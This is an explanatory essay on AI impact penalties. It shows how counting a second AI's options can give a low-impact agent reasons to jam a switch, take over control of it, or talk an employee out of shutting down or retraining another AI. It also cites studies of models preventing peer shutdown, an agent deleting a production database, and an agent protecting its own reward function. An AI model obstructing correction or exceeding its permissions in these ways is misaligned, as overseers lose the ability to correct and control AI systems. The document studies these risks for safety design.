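# Impact Penalties That Count Other AI Systems' Options, and the Incentive to Obstruct Human Correction

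## Impact penalties and the human who switches off another AI

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed the world. An agent under such a penalty is called a low-impact agent. Most are reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that choose actions, receive a number called the reward after each one, and learn to collect as much reward as they can. The reward describes the task, and the penalty stands for everything else that people might care about. Designers usually measure impact by options, comparing what an agent could still achieve from the present state of the world with what it could have achieved from some reference state.

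A difficulty appears when that world includes a second AI system. Suppose a company runs a low-impact agent that files invoices ("the agent") and a second AI that answers customers' letters. The second AI has started to answer them badly, so an employee decides to shut it down permanently. The agent works on the same machines and could prevent the shutdown or let it happen, and the invoices get filed either way. But the shutdown removes everything the second AI could have gone on to do. If the penalty counts that as a loss, the agent may score higher by obstructing the employee than by staying out of the way. Here, a "correction" means shutting down, retraining or otherwise changing an AI system, and the "corrector" is the person who carries it out. Whether the agent has a reason to obstruct depends on design choices in the penalty that look technical and rather harmless.

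Workplaces of this kind are becoming common. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a growing share of language models' interactions are with other models, with one model directing several others, running experiments on them or reviewing their work. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that language models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to prevent the shutdown of other models without being told to. The study involved no impact penalty, so it gives reason to take the behaviour seriously but doesn't show whether a penalty can produce it. No published experiment seems to have combined a low-impact agent, a second AI and a human corrector, so the figures below for that combination are calculated from published formulas.

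### Why designers penalise impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the field's standard example of a harmful side effect. A robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets, the walls and many other things nobody thought to mention. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify serious damage elsewhere. The paper also argues that unplanned changes should be expected to be bad on average, because the world as people have left it already reflects some of their preferences, and a disturbance is more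 likely to spoil that arrangement than to improve it.

In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had misread a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor. The incident is an imperfect parallel to the vase, which stands for a rule that nobody wrote down. The Live Science headline quotes text that the agent produced afterwards, which suggests that the agent had been given principles and broke them.

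Two papers give reasons for a penalty to measure options rather than how different the world looks. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may want other things done later in the same place, such as putting flowers in a vase, which is impossible if the agent has broken it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) had made a similar argument in *Conservative Agency*, but focused on the designers' own mistakes. They treat writing a reward function as a game of several rounds in which the designers supply a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers then see what went wrong and supply a better one. The better reward comes too late if a factory robot has already smashed expensive equipment. An agent that stays able to do well on many different rewards will probably stay able to do well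 on the right one, even if no one yet knows which that is. In their small test environments, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce the protective effect.

Turner and colleagues want the penalty so that humans can still correct a mistake after making it. If an agent's impact penalty led it to block humans from correcting another AI, the penalty would defeat that purpose.

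### The general formula

A *state* is a full description of the modelled world at one moment. At each time step $t$, the agent receives the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step until it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the task continues for another step. A *value function* gives the total discounted reward that a policy collects on average from each state onwards, and the optimal value of a state is the highest such total that any policy achieves. A *no-op* is the action of doing nothing, which has the same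 effect as if the agent were off for that step.

With these terms, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term, $r$, is the reward for the task. The function $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state, marked with a prime, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of deviation.

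The penalty lets the agent distinguish needless side effects from necessary ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent can cross the room without breaking the vase but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each kind of breakage produces a deviation of 0.1 and $\beta$ is 10, so that each incurs a penalty of 1. If the agent loses 0.2 in reward from the time it takes to walk round the vase, it walks round. If the omelette earns a reward of 50, it breaks the eggs. A hard rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette at any reward.

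Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 on gridworlds, which are small puzzles on a board of squares. They kept whichever value scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences that the agent never saw. Designers rarely have such a measure outside a puzzle, so the right $\beta$ is harder to find there.

The deviation $d$ compares the present state with a baseline state $s'_t$, for which the literature has three main candidates. Suppose the agent has taken ten steps. The *starting-state baseline*, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction baseline*, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing in all ten steps. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now had the agent taken its first nine actions but done nothing at the tenth step. The number in brackets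 is the time at which the agent's imagined inactivity begins.

Each baseline fails in some cases, often because people expect too much of it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard of good performance. Krakovna and colleagues likewise noted in 2020 that the default course of events can be bad, but that it does not count as a side effect of the agent's actions because the agent did not cause it.

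A baseline set only one step back misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two steps later, the baseline by then also includes the broken vase, so the penalty misses the damage. Designers therefore add an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. They run one forecast from the state after the action and another from the state after the no-op, and compare the two.

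All of this assumes that the agent can predict the effects of acting and of doing nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, splits the problem into a default world, a measure of impact and a model good enough to predict an action's effects. Krakovna and colleagues gave their test agent a perfect model of the effects of doing nothing, which no office agent will have.

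### Measuring lost options

The simplest measure of deviation asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, distance drops out and only the chance of ever getting there matters.

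One could then penalise $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the *unreachability* of the baseline. But any irreversible act raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no extra penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed this failure on a gridworld in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways. The agent can then push it back, but ends up on a different side of the box from where it started, so it has not restored the starting state exactly. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, and agents with that penalty took the short route under every baseline.

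*Relative reachability* repairs this by looking at all states and not just one:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big).$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the possible states. The formula averages the loss in reachability, compared with the baseline, over these states. For example, a room with two vases has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose anyone can break a vase but no one can mend one, and distance does not matter. From the baseline, with both vases whole, all four states are reachable. If the agent breaks the first vase, two of the four become permanently unreachable, and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, three are unreachable, and the penalty is 0.75, so breaking the second vase now adds 0.25. On the box puzzle, agents with this measure took the longer, safe route.

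*Attainable utility* replaces reachable states with earnable rewards. The designer picks $m$ auxiliary reward functions, $r_1$ to $r_m$, which need have nothing to do with the task, and measures how the agent's ability to score on each of them has changed:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|V_j(s'_t) - V_j(s_t)\big|, \qquad V_j(s) = \max_\pi \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_r^k\, r_j(s_k^\pi).$$

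$V_j(s)$ is the largest discounted reward that the agent could collect from state $s$ if $r_j$ were its goal, and $s_k^\pi$ is the state it reaches after following $\pi$ for $k$ steps. If outcomes are random, we average over them. Relative reachability is close to a special case in which every state has its own reward function that gives 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise.

The two formulas also differ in what they do with gains. Relative reachability cuts off negative differences at zero, so it penalises only falls in value. Attainable utility takes the absolute difference and penalises rises as well. Krakovna and colleagues put both into one general form,

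$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big),$$

in which $x$ runs over the sources of value, whether states or reward functions, and $w_x$ is a weight. With $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$ the result is a *losses-only penalty*; with $f(z) = |z|$ it is an *every-change penalty*. Either choice works with either measure. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for instance, joins the stepwise inaction baseline to a penalty on negative effects alone.

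Breaking a vase illustrates the difference between the two variants. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards and a discount of 0.9. The first reward is 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, so its value falls from $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ to 0 when the vase breaks. The second is 1 for every step on which the vase is broken. Its value rises from 9 to 10, because the agent initially needs one step to break the vase. The losses-only penalty is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5, and the every-change penalty is the average of 10 and 1, which is 5.5. The difference is small here, but it could be large when an action affects whether some system keeps running.

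Turner and colleagues, who introduced attainable utility, wrote their penalty directly in terms of actions. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the value, under the auxiliary reward $R_i$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally for $R_i$ from then on, and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

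This formula uses the stepwise inaction baseline: it compares every action with doing nothing at the same moment, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is too high, it keeps the agent from acting. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and raises the fraction to 1, so the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$. This is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, so the agent never finishes its task.

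These calculations are hard to scale. Exact relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues concede is infeasible for anything more complex than a gridworld. Later designers have tended to borrow the idea without the exact calculation. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite relative reachability as a precedent for a five-level scale that rates how far an agent's tool calls allow recovery, which they applied to 536 tools. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, stays closer to the original by extending attainable utility to agents that observe only part of the state. He ranks the resulting penalty fourth among five objectives, above the task but below deference to humans and preservation of the off switch.

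### The running example

Suppose the employee will permanently switch off the second AI at the next step unless the invoice agent intervenes. The agent can do nothing, jam the switch permanently, or talk the employee out of the decision and leave the switch working. All three options earn the same reward on the invoices, so any preference among them must come from the penalty.

The second AI's option value is 1 while it runs and 0 when it is off, and the discount factor is 0.9. A second AI that could earn 0.1 at every step forever would have this value, because $0.1 / (1 - 0.9) = 1$. The value of 1 is based on what the second AI could do if left running and does not depend on the employee's plan, which affects the calculation only through what happens at the next step.

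| The agent's course | Second AI after the next step | Its option value | Can the employee still switch it off later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Off for good | 0 | Nothing left to switch off |
| Jams the switch | Running | 1 | No |
| Talks the employee out of it | Running | 1 | Yes |

The entries for jamming and persuading are identical in the third column but very different in the fourth. Persuasion could mean anything from pointing out an error in the employee's reasoning to manipulating the employee, and the example doesn't specify which. It uses a shutdown rather than retraining because the arithmetic is simpler. A shutdown takes all of the second AI's options to zero, while retraining would lower some and raise others.

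The discount factor matters because some penalties recur. If the loss of 1 enters the agent's reward at every step from its choice onwards, the total penalty is $\beta(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 10\beta$, compared with $\beta$ if it enters once. Whether the agent is penalized at all, and whether the penalty recurs, depends first on whether the sum includes the second AI's options and then on the baseline. The formulas above value what the agent itself can attain, but a designer can also include other agents' prospects, as *Be Considerate* (2021) does with their future welfare and agency.

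The test for this result comes from a 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. It sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the penalty or other auxiliary term, and compares the available courses of action with the default, which here is doing nothing. If another course does better than the default, there is an *interference incentive*. In the example, this means the penalty alone gives the agent a reason to jam the switch or change the employee's mind.

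## Whose options the penalty counts

The running example gives the second AI an option value of 1 but doesn't specify how that value enters another agent's penalty. The original penalties don't include it, so a shutdown of the second AI affects them only if it changes the agent's own prospects. Under *direct counting*, the designer adds the second AI's prospects to the sum as a separate item. Under *counting through the principal*, the second AI's options count only as part of what its principal, here the company, can do. A shutdown then counts as a loss only to the extent that the company can do less afterwards.

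### Only the agent's own options

An agent that answers only for its own options might seem to have no stake in another AI's shutdown. But the second AI is part of the world, and some of the states that the agent could reach are states in which that AI is running. Suppose the model of the office has one feature for the second AI, on or off, and everything else in the office can take $k$ different states. That makes $2k$ states in all. While the second AI runs and either future is still open, the agent can reach every one of them. After a permanent shutdown it can reach only the $k$ states in which the second AI is off. With undiscounted reachability ($\gamma_r = 1$), the loss is

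$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{2k}\big(k \cdot (1 - 0) + k \cdot (1 - 1)\big) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The penalty for breaking one of two vases was the same 0.5, for the same reason. The calculation doesn't depend on what the second AI can do, so the penalty for permanently turning off a capable assistant is 1/2, the same as for a desk lamp.

A permanent jam keeps the second AI running forever, so the other $k$ states, in which it is off, become unreachable and the loss is again 1/2. (To keep the count simple, the description of the state leaves out the condition of the switch itself.) So the agent has no reason to prefer a permanent jam to a shutdown, but it does have a reason to take over the switch. If it locks the switch with a password that only it knows, the second AI stays on, the agent can still turn it off at any time, all $2k$ states remain reachable, and the loss is 0. The employee can no longer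 use the switch, but this doesn't change the loss because reachability depends on the agent's own best policy.

Discounting breaks the tie between the shutdown and the permanent jam by giving the jam the smaller penalty. In the smallest case, $k = 1$, with $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the "on" state has a reachability of 1 because the second AI is already running, and the "off" state, one step away, has a reachability of 0.9. Averaged over the two states, the loss is 0.5 for a shutdown, which makes "on" unreachable, and 0.45 for a jam, which makes "off" unreachable. All these figures assume that the penalty compares the result with a world in which the second AI still runs, and whether it does depends on the baseline.

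Attainable utility can give a much smaller figure. The random auxiliary rewards of Turner and colleagues, 30 by default, give each state a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can go to whichever reachable state has the highest number and stay there, and ignore the time this takes. The highest of $n$ such numbers is $n/(n+1)$ on average. With $k = 1$, the shutdown lowers the agent's best reward per step from 2/3 to 1/2. With $k = 100$, it lowers it from 200/201 to 100/101, a drop of about 0.005, because one of the hundred remaining states is nearly always almost as good as the best state lost. Relative reachability gives 1/2 in both cases. In the running example, even 0.005 would determine what the agent does, since every course earns the same task reward, but in a real office the slightest disadvantage to jamming the switch would outweigh it.

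Designers could also give each state its own weight in relative reachability, perhaps learned from human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this because people value some states much more than others. The penalty for the shutdown would then be the total weight of the states in which the second AI is running. If people considered those states worthless, the penalty would be zero, but someone would have to tell the agent this before the employee tried to shut the second AI down.

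The own-options reading is still in use, for example in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). The paper criticizes attainable utility for other reasons: designers must compute an optimal value function for every auxiliary reward, have no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and get no guarantee about how often the agent will break the rules. Its method accepts arbitrary scoring functions in place of those values, so designers could apparently score a second AI's options as well.

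### Adding the second AI's options directly

The case for counting others' options directly is that an agent's own options can be a poor guide to them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) argues that a designer needs to consider effects on others explicitly. The 2022 version of *Be Considerate*, by the same team, tests this with agents that use a kitchen one after another. In one test, the first agent's cooking contaminates the kitchen and the next cook has an allergy. An agent that protected only its own future options spent one extra step on cleaning, which would have been enough for itself, but the next cook couldn't cook at all. An agent whose reward included the next cook's prospects spent two steps on disinfecting, and the next cook lost no time. In another test, a tall agent that considered only itself put the salt on the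 top shelf, where the shorter cook needed an extra step to get it.

Their formula gives each agent $i$ a *caring coefficient* $\alpha_i$, which sets how much that agent's prospects count. The acting agent is number 1 and has the task reward $r_1$. When it reaches a terminal state $s'$, which ends its task, it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s').$$

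At every earlier step, the acting agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$. It may not know what the other agents want, so each $V^{(i)}_j$ is one guess at agent $i$'s value function, and $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that the guess is right.

This sum rewards help as well as punishing harm. To concentrate on harm, the paper offers a variant with a single coefficient $\alpha_2$ for everyone else, in which the double sum becomes

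$$\sum_V P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big).$$

The comparison with $s_0$ uses the starting state as the baseline and, like a losses-only penalty, ignores increases in value. In a test with six agents who all want to play with the same doll, the acting agent left the doll close to the majority when it used the plain average. When it used the variant, it put the doll back where it had been, because moving it would have made things worse for agent 6.

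The garden experiment comes closest to the office problem. Three agents want to get from a starting point to an exit, and each loses 1 for every step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if anyone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. It walks straight through the garden if agent 2's coefficient is 0, and around it if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which also keeps others out and forces agent 3 onto the longer path.

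If agent 3 walks through the garden, agent 2 loses 20. At a coefficient of 10, this takes 200 off the acting agent's total. Building the fence takes off only 50, plus a little for agent 3's few extra steps, so the acting agent does much better by building it. At a coefficient of 1, the crossing takes off only 20, and the fence isn't worth building. The break-even coefficient is a little above 2.5.

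The second AI corresponds to agent 2, the employee to agent 3, and the jammed switch to the fence. The acting agent can avoid doing harm itself by walking round the garden. It builds the fence to stop agent 3, because the formula includes agent 2's prospects regardless of who threatens them. An agent that counted the second AI's prospects in the same way would have the same kind of reason to shield that AI from the employee.

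The comparison is limited because the other agents in the experiment follow fixed policies and act only after the acting agent has finished. Agent 3 can't take down the fence, complain about it, or switch off the agent that built it, but an employee might do all of these. The 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* also tested two agents that act at the same time, but the other agent's policy was still fixed. In that test, a coefficient just above 1/90 was enough to make the acting agent return a shared key, because returning it left that agent 1 worse off and the other agent 90 better off. Very small coefficients can therefore change what an agent does when someone else has a lot to lose, as an AI facing permanent shutdown does if the penalty counts its options.

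Agent 3 is also just a passer-by, whereas the employee has authority over the second AI and a good reason to use it. The formula doesn't represent authority, but it can give the employee a coefficient. Let $L$ be the employee's loss from the jam, including the badly answered letters and the lost chance to correct the second AI later. If the second AI's option value is 1, the formula favours the jam only if $\alpha_{AI} > \alpha_{employee} \cdot L$. A designer could choose coefficients that favour the correction, but would first have to estimate $L$.

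The experiment used the plain sum, so strictly speaking it tested a reward for others' welfare, not an impact penalty. Under the variant with the minimum, whether the fence earns anything depends on agent 2's starting value. If that value already accounts for agent 3's walk through the garden, the fence only raises agent 2 above it, and the variant gives no credit for increases. If the starting value leaves out the walk, the fence prevents a loss. The running example matches the second case, because the second AI's option value of 1 ignores the employee's plan.

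Direct counting also needs a common unit. The 2022 paper acknowledges that different agents may collect rewards on very different scales and that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. An AI's reward scale is arbitrary. If engineers multiply all of the second AI's rewards by ten, its best policy stays the same, but its prospects and any threat to them count ten times as much in the invoice agent's sum. Setting the second AI's coefficient to zero would remove the invoice agent's reason to protect that AI from the employee, but also its reason not to damage that AI while filing invoices.

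*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a method that doesn't need the other agent's reward function. The agent uses its own experience to estimate how much reward it would collect in the other agent's place. A selfishness parameter sets the balance between this estimate and the agent's own value. In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat, each can harm the other by colliding with it, and the robot earns 1 for every step it stays in operation. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but learned more slowly, since harming the cat also removes the only danger in the room. The experiment did not involve correction, but an agent that is rewarded for staying in operation and uses its own rewards to value another's situation would also put a high value on a second AI staying in operation, even if that AI had no such goal.

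Dividing the blame for side effects among agents doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to obstruct correction either. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that do no damage alone but cause trouble together, for example by blocking a corridor with large shelves. Its method splits the joint penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced it by changing what it controlled. If the side effects included the second AI's shutdown, an agent that could have prevented it would get more of the blame than one that could not. However, the method relies on a central monitor with an explicit model of the side effects, which designers supply or the monitor learns from human feedback. People could use that model to exempt shutdowns by authorised staff.

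### Shutdown and retraining

Unlike a permanent shutdown, retraining usually changes the second AI's goals but leaves most of its abilities intact, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how the penalty values those abilities.

Suppose the second AI's old reward function favored answering letters quickly, and the employee retrains it to answer them correctly. One way to value its options is to measure how much reward it could get on each of many arbitrary goals if it pursued that goal. The retrained AI could still write fast replies, or do many other things, if it had a reason to, so its scores hardly change and the penalty is close to zero. Another way is to measure how much reward it will actually get under its old reward function. Before the retraining it got 0.1 per step, for a total value of 1. If its slower, better replies get only 0.02 per step under that function, its value falls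 to 0.2.

| Correction | Loss over many arbitrary goals, based on what the second AI could do | Loss under the old reward function, based on what it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining | About 0 | 0.8 |

The loss is large only if the designer uses the old reward function and forecasts the second AI's actual behaviour. If the designer instead measures how much the second AI *could* earn under the old function, as attainable utility does, the loss from retraining is again almost zero. *Be Considerate* allows value functions based on the policies that other agents actually follow, so a penalty built that way could include the full 0.8. Some retraining removes abilities, for instance when engineers want a model to be unable to do something dangerous, and then there is also a loss when the penalty uses arbitrary goals.

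Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows how an agent's old reward function can lead it to avoid switching to a new one. In its simulations, an agent builds cars and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. It can take an action that builds just as many cars but changes its reward for electric cars. If the new reward is below 2, the change makes no difference because the agent would still build petrol cars. If the new reward is exactly 2, the agent might start building electric cars, which are worth only 1 under the original function, so it avoids the action.

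That agent protects its own reward function. A low-impact agent whose penalty includes the second AI's old reward function would use the same test to protect that function. Retraining that left the second AI's behaviour unchanged would incur no penalty, but the penalty for allowing retraining would grow the more thoroughly it removed the old behaviour. Replacing the old function in the penalty after the retraining would be too late to prevent interference, because the agent decides whether to interfere beforehand.

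The result is different again under a reachability penalty. If the description of the world includes which version of the second AI is installed, a permanent replacement makes half the states unreachable, as a permanent shutdown does. If the company keeps a copy of the old version that the agent could have restored, those states stay reachable and the undiscounted loss is zero. The undiscounted loss is also zero for a shutdown that someone can reverse.

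### Turner and Holtman on modelling other players

In July 2020, Turner and Holtman discussed whether a penalty needs to represent other players at all, in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), by Vika (Victoria Krakovna). Holtman asked whether an agent that must drive over one human, some pigeons or some cats could make the choice people would want just by adding up lost options. Turner replied that impact measures are meant both to stop advanced AI systems from seeking power on a catastrophic scale and to prevent ordinary side effects, such as broken vases. He thought the second aim was hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent. He conceded that preventing ordinary side effects would eventually require a richer model, partly because some happen too far from the agent to affect its own options. A vase breaking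 on the other side of the planet is one example, and an effect on a second AI on a distant company's servers would presumably be another.

For the first job, Turner thought it enough that "the AI not gain much power for itself", without directly accounting for anyone else's power. Holtman replied that seeking power becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seeking parties with different goals share an environment, so he wanted models with at least two players. He then narrowed his claim, saying he was less concerned with what the AI's own model contains than with what "we ourselves" need to understand the problem. Control over an agent's future reward function is a form of power over that agent, and to define a safety property about such control, he had needed to add things to his model that the agent's reward function did not require.

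The office example gives each of them some support. A limit on the agent's own power would count against the password-protected switch, which lets the agent control whether the second AI runs. It would do much less to discourage a permanent jam, because then nobody controls the switch, including the agent. The problem there is that the employee can no longer correct the second AI, and describing it requires mentioning the employee. So Holtman seems right that the people who design and test a penalty need several players in their model. That doesn't mean the penalty should count all of those players' options, and direct counting shows what can happen when it does. Vika took a position in between. She wanted to keep such detail to a minimum but doubted that designers could avoid it entirely, and she thought agents might learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

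Turner later mentored a project on power among several players. In it, Jacob Stavrianos defines a player's power as the highest reward it can expect, averaged over the goals it might have, given everyone else's strategies. In games where the players' rewards always add up to the same constant, their powers add up to at least that constant, and equal it only when every player is already making the best response to the others. For example, two chess beginners can both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes.

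On this definition, an AI whose operator is certain to switch it off at the next step has little power even while it runs, so the shutdown takes almost nothing from it. By contrast, an option value that ignores the employee's plan falls from 1 to 0. The page also has a later warning against treating reward functions as specifications of an AI's goals, because rewards shape what an AI learns but don't necessarily become what it pursues. The calculations in the office example therefore describe an agent that plans by the formula, which a trained agent may not do.

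More recently, Heitzig and Potham (2025) took up Holtman's side of the question in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They propose an objective that has AI agents explicitly empower people and manage the balance of power between people and AI systems. It combines different people's long-term power in a way that disfavors inequality and risk, and it allows for a wide range of possible human goals and for people's limited rationality. The objective requires a model with many players, but it adds up only human power.

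## Comparing the world with how it started

A penalty that includes the second AI's options must compare them with a baseline. The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline. The second AI was running when the invoice agent started, so the employee's decision to shut it down counts as a departure from the baseline, even though the agent had no part in it.

### The formal test for interference

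Krakovna and colleagues put their 2020 test for an interference incentive into a formula. With the task reward at zero, the agent receives only an auxiliary reward, $r_{aux}$, which for an impact penalty is $-\beta d$. Each policy $\pi$ then has a *no-reward value*,

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{aux}(s_k)\right],$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps. One policy, $\pi'$, is the default, for example doing nothing at every step. There is an interference incentive if some other policy $\pi_{int}$ does strictly better:

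$$W_{\pi_{int}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

The definition applies whether or not the other policy does any harm. Krakovna and colleagues assume that an agent should depart from the default only for the sake of its task, so an agent that caught a falling vase unasked would also count as interfering. An incentive to interfere doesn't guarantee that the agent will do so. If obstructing the employee reduced the number of invoices the invoice agent could process by enough, it would leave the switch alone.

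With the starting-state baseline, the test often requires no arithmetic. A world that stays as it was has a deviation of zero at every step, and no policy can do better than that. Doing nothing achieves zero only if nothing else changes the world. If someone else is about to change it, and the agent can prevent this while causing a smaller change itself, the agent has an interference incentive.

### A world with two states

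The 2020 paper illustrates the definition with the smallest world in which interference can occur. It has two states, which we can call "second AI on" and "second AI off". The world starts in "on". If the agent follows the default, the world moves to "off" permanently. The agent can instead take an action that keeps the world in "on".

The auxiliary reward in this example gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, and is not yet a penalty. Each task is to reach one particular state. $F(\text{on})$ and $F(\text{off})$ are the weights on the two tasks, and a task that takes $n$ steps to complete is worth $\gamma^n$. At every step the agent receives $\beta(1-\gamma)$ times the weighted sum of these values, where $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the current task ends at that step and a future one begins.

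While the second AI is on, the task "on" is already complete and worth 1, and the task "off" is one step away and worth $\gamma$. After the shutdown, "on" is worth 0 and "off" is worth 1. Both courses earn the same at the first step, before anything has changed. Adding up all later steps gives

$$\text{keep it on: } \gamma\beta\big(F(\text{on}) + \gamma F(\text{off})\big), \qquad \text{let it go off: } \gamma\beta F(\text{off}).$$

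Keeping it on is better if

$$F(\text{on}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{off}).$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, interfering earns the agent more later auxiliary reward than the default only if the weight on "on" exceeds a tenth of the weight on "off". With a discount factor of 0.99, it only has to exceed 1% of that weight. Krakovna and colleagues gave all future tasks equal weight in their experiments. With equal weights and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's later auxiliary reward is about $0.985\beta$ if it interferes and $0.495\beta$ by default, so interfering nearly doubles it.

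The condition is so lopsided because one mistake loses far more than the other. Someone who later wants the second AI off loses only one step if it was left on, but someone who later wants it on loses everything if it was shut off for good. The incentive therefore disappears only when the designer is almost certain that nobody will want the second AI again. The employee has more or less reached that conclusion, but the designer chose the weights before the problem with the letters came up.

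The example also assumes that the agent can turn the second AI off later. If it could keep the second AI on only by jamming the switch permanently, the task "off" would be worth 0 from then on, and the agent would gain by interfering only if $F(\text{on})$ exceeded $F(\text{off})$. With equal weights, interfering and not interfering would score the same. Reachability gave the same pattern when the penalty counted only the agent's own options, in that the agent gains by taking over the switch but not by destroying it.

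A losses-only penalty with the starting-state baseline creates an interference incentive whenever the weight on "on", $F(\text{on})$, is above zero, whereas this reward does so only above a threshold. Keeping the second AI on leaves the world in its starting state and incurs no penalty. The shutdown makes "on" unreachable, which incurs a penalty proportional to $F(\text{on})$, with no credit for "off" having come one step closer.

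### The office shutdown

With direct counting, an agent that does nothing incurs the loss of the second AI's option value, which is 1. The baseline never moves, so the agent incurs that loss again at every step.

| The agent's course | Loss at each step | Total penalty ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1 | $10\beta$ |
| Jams the switch | 0 | 0 |
| Talks the employee out of it | 0 | 0 |

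So the agent has an interference incentive for every positive $\beta$, and it would give up any amount of task reward below $10\beta$ to prevent the shutdown. Under this calculation, it has no reason to prefer persuasion to sabotage. If the penalty also counted the broken switch, the agent would prefer persuasion, but doing nothing would still incur a penalty of $10\beta$.

When the second AI is retrained, the loss of 0.8 under its old reward function also recurs at every step and adds up to $8\beta$. If the penalty uses many arbitrary goals instead, the incentive to prevent retraining almost disappears.

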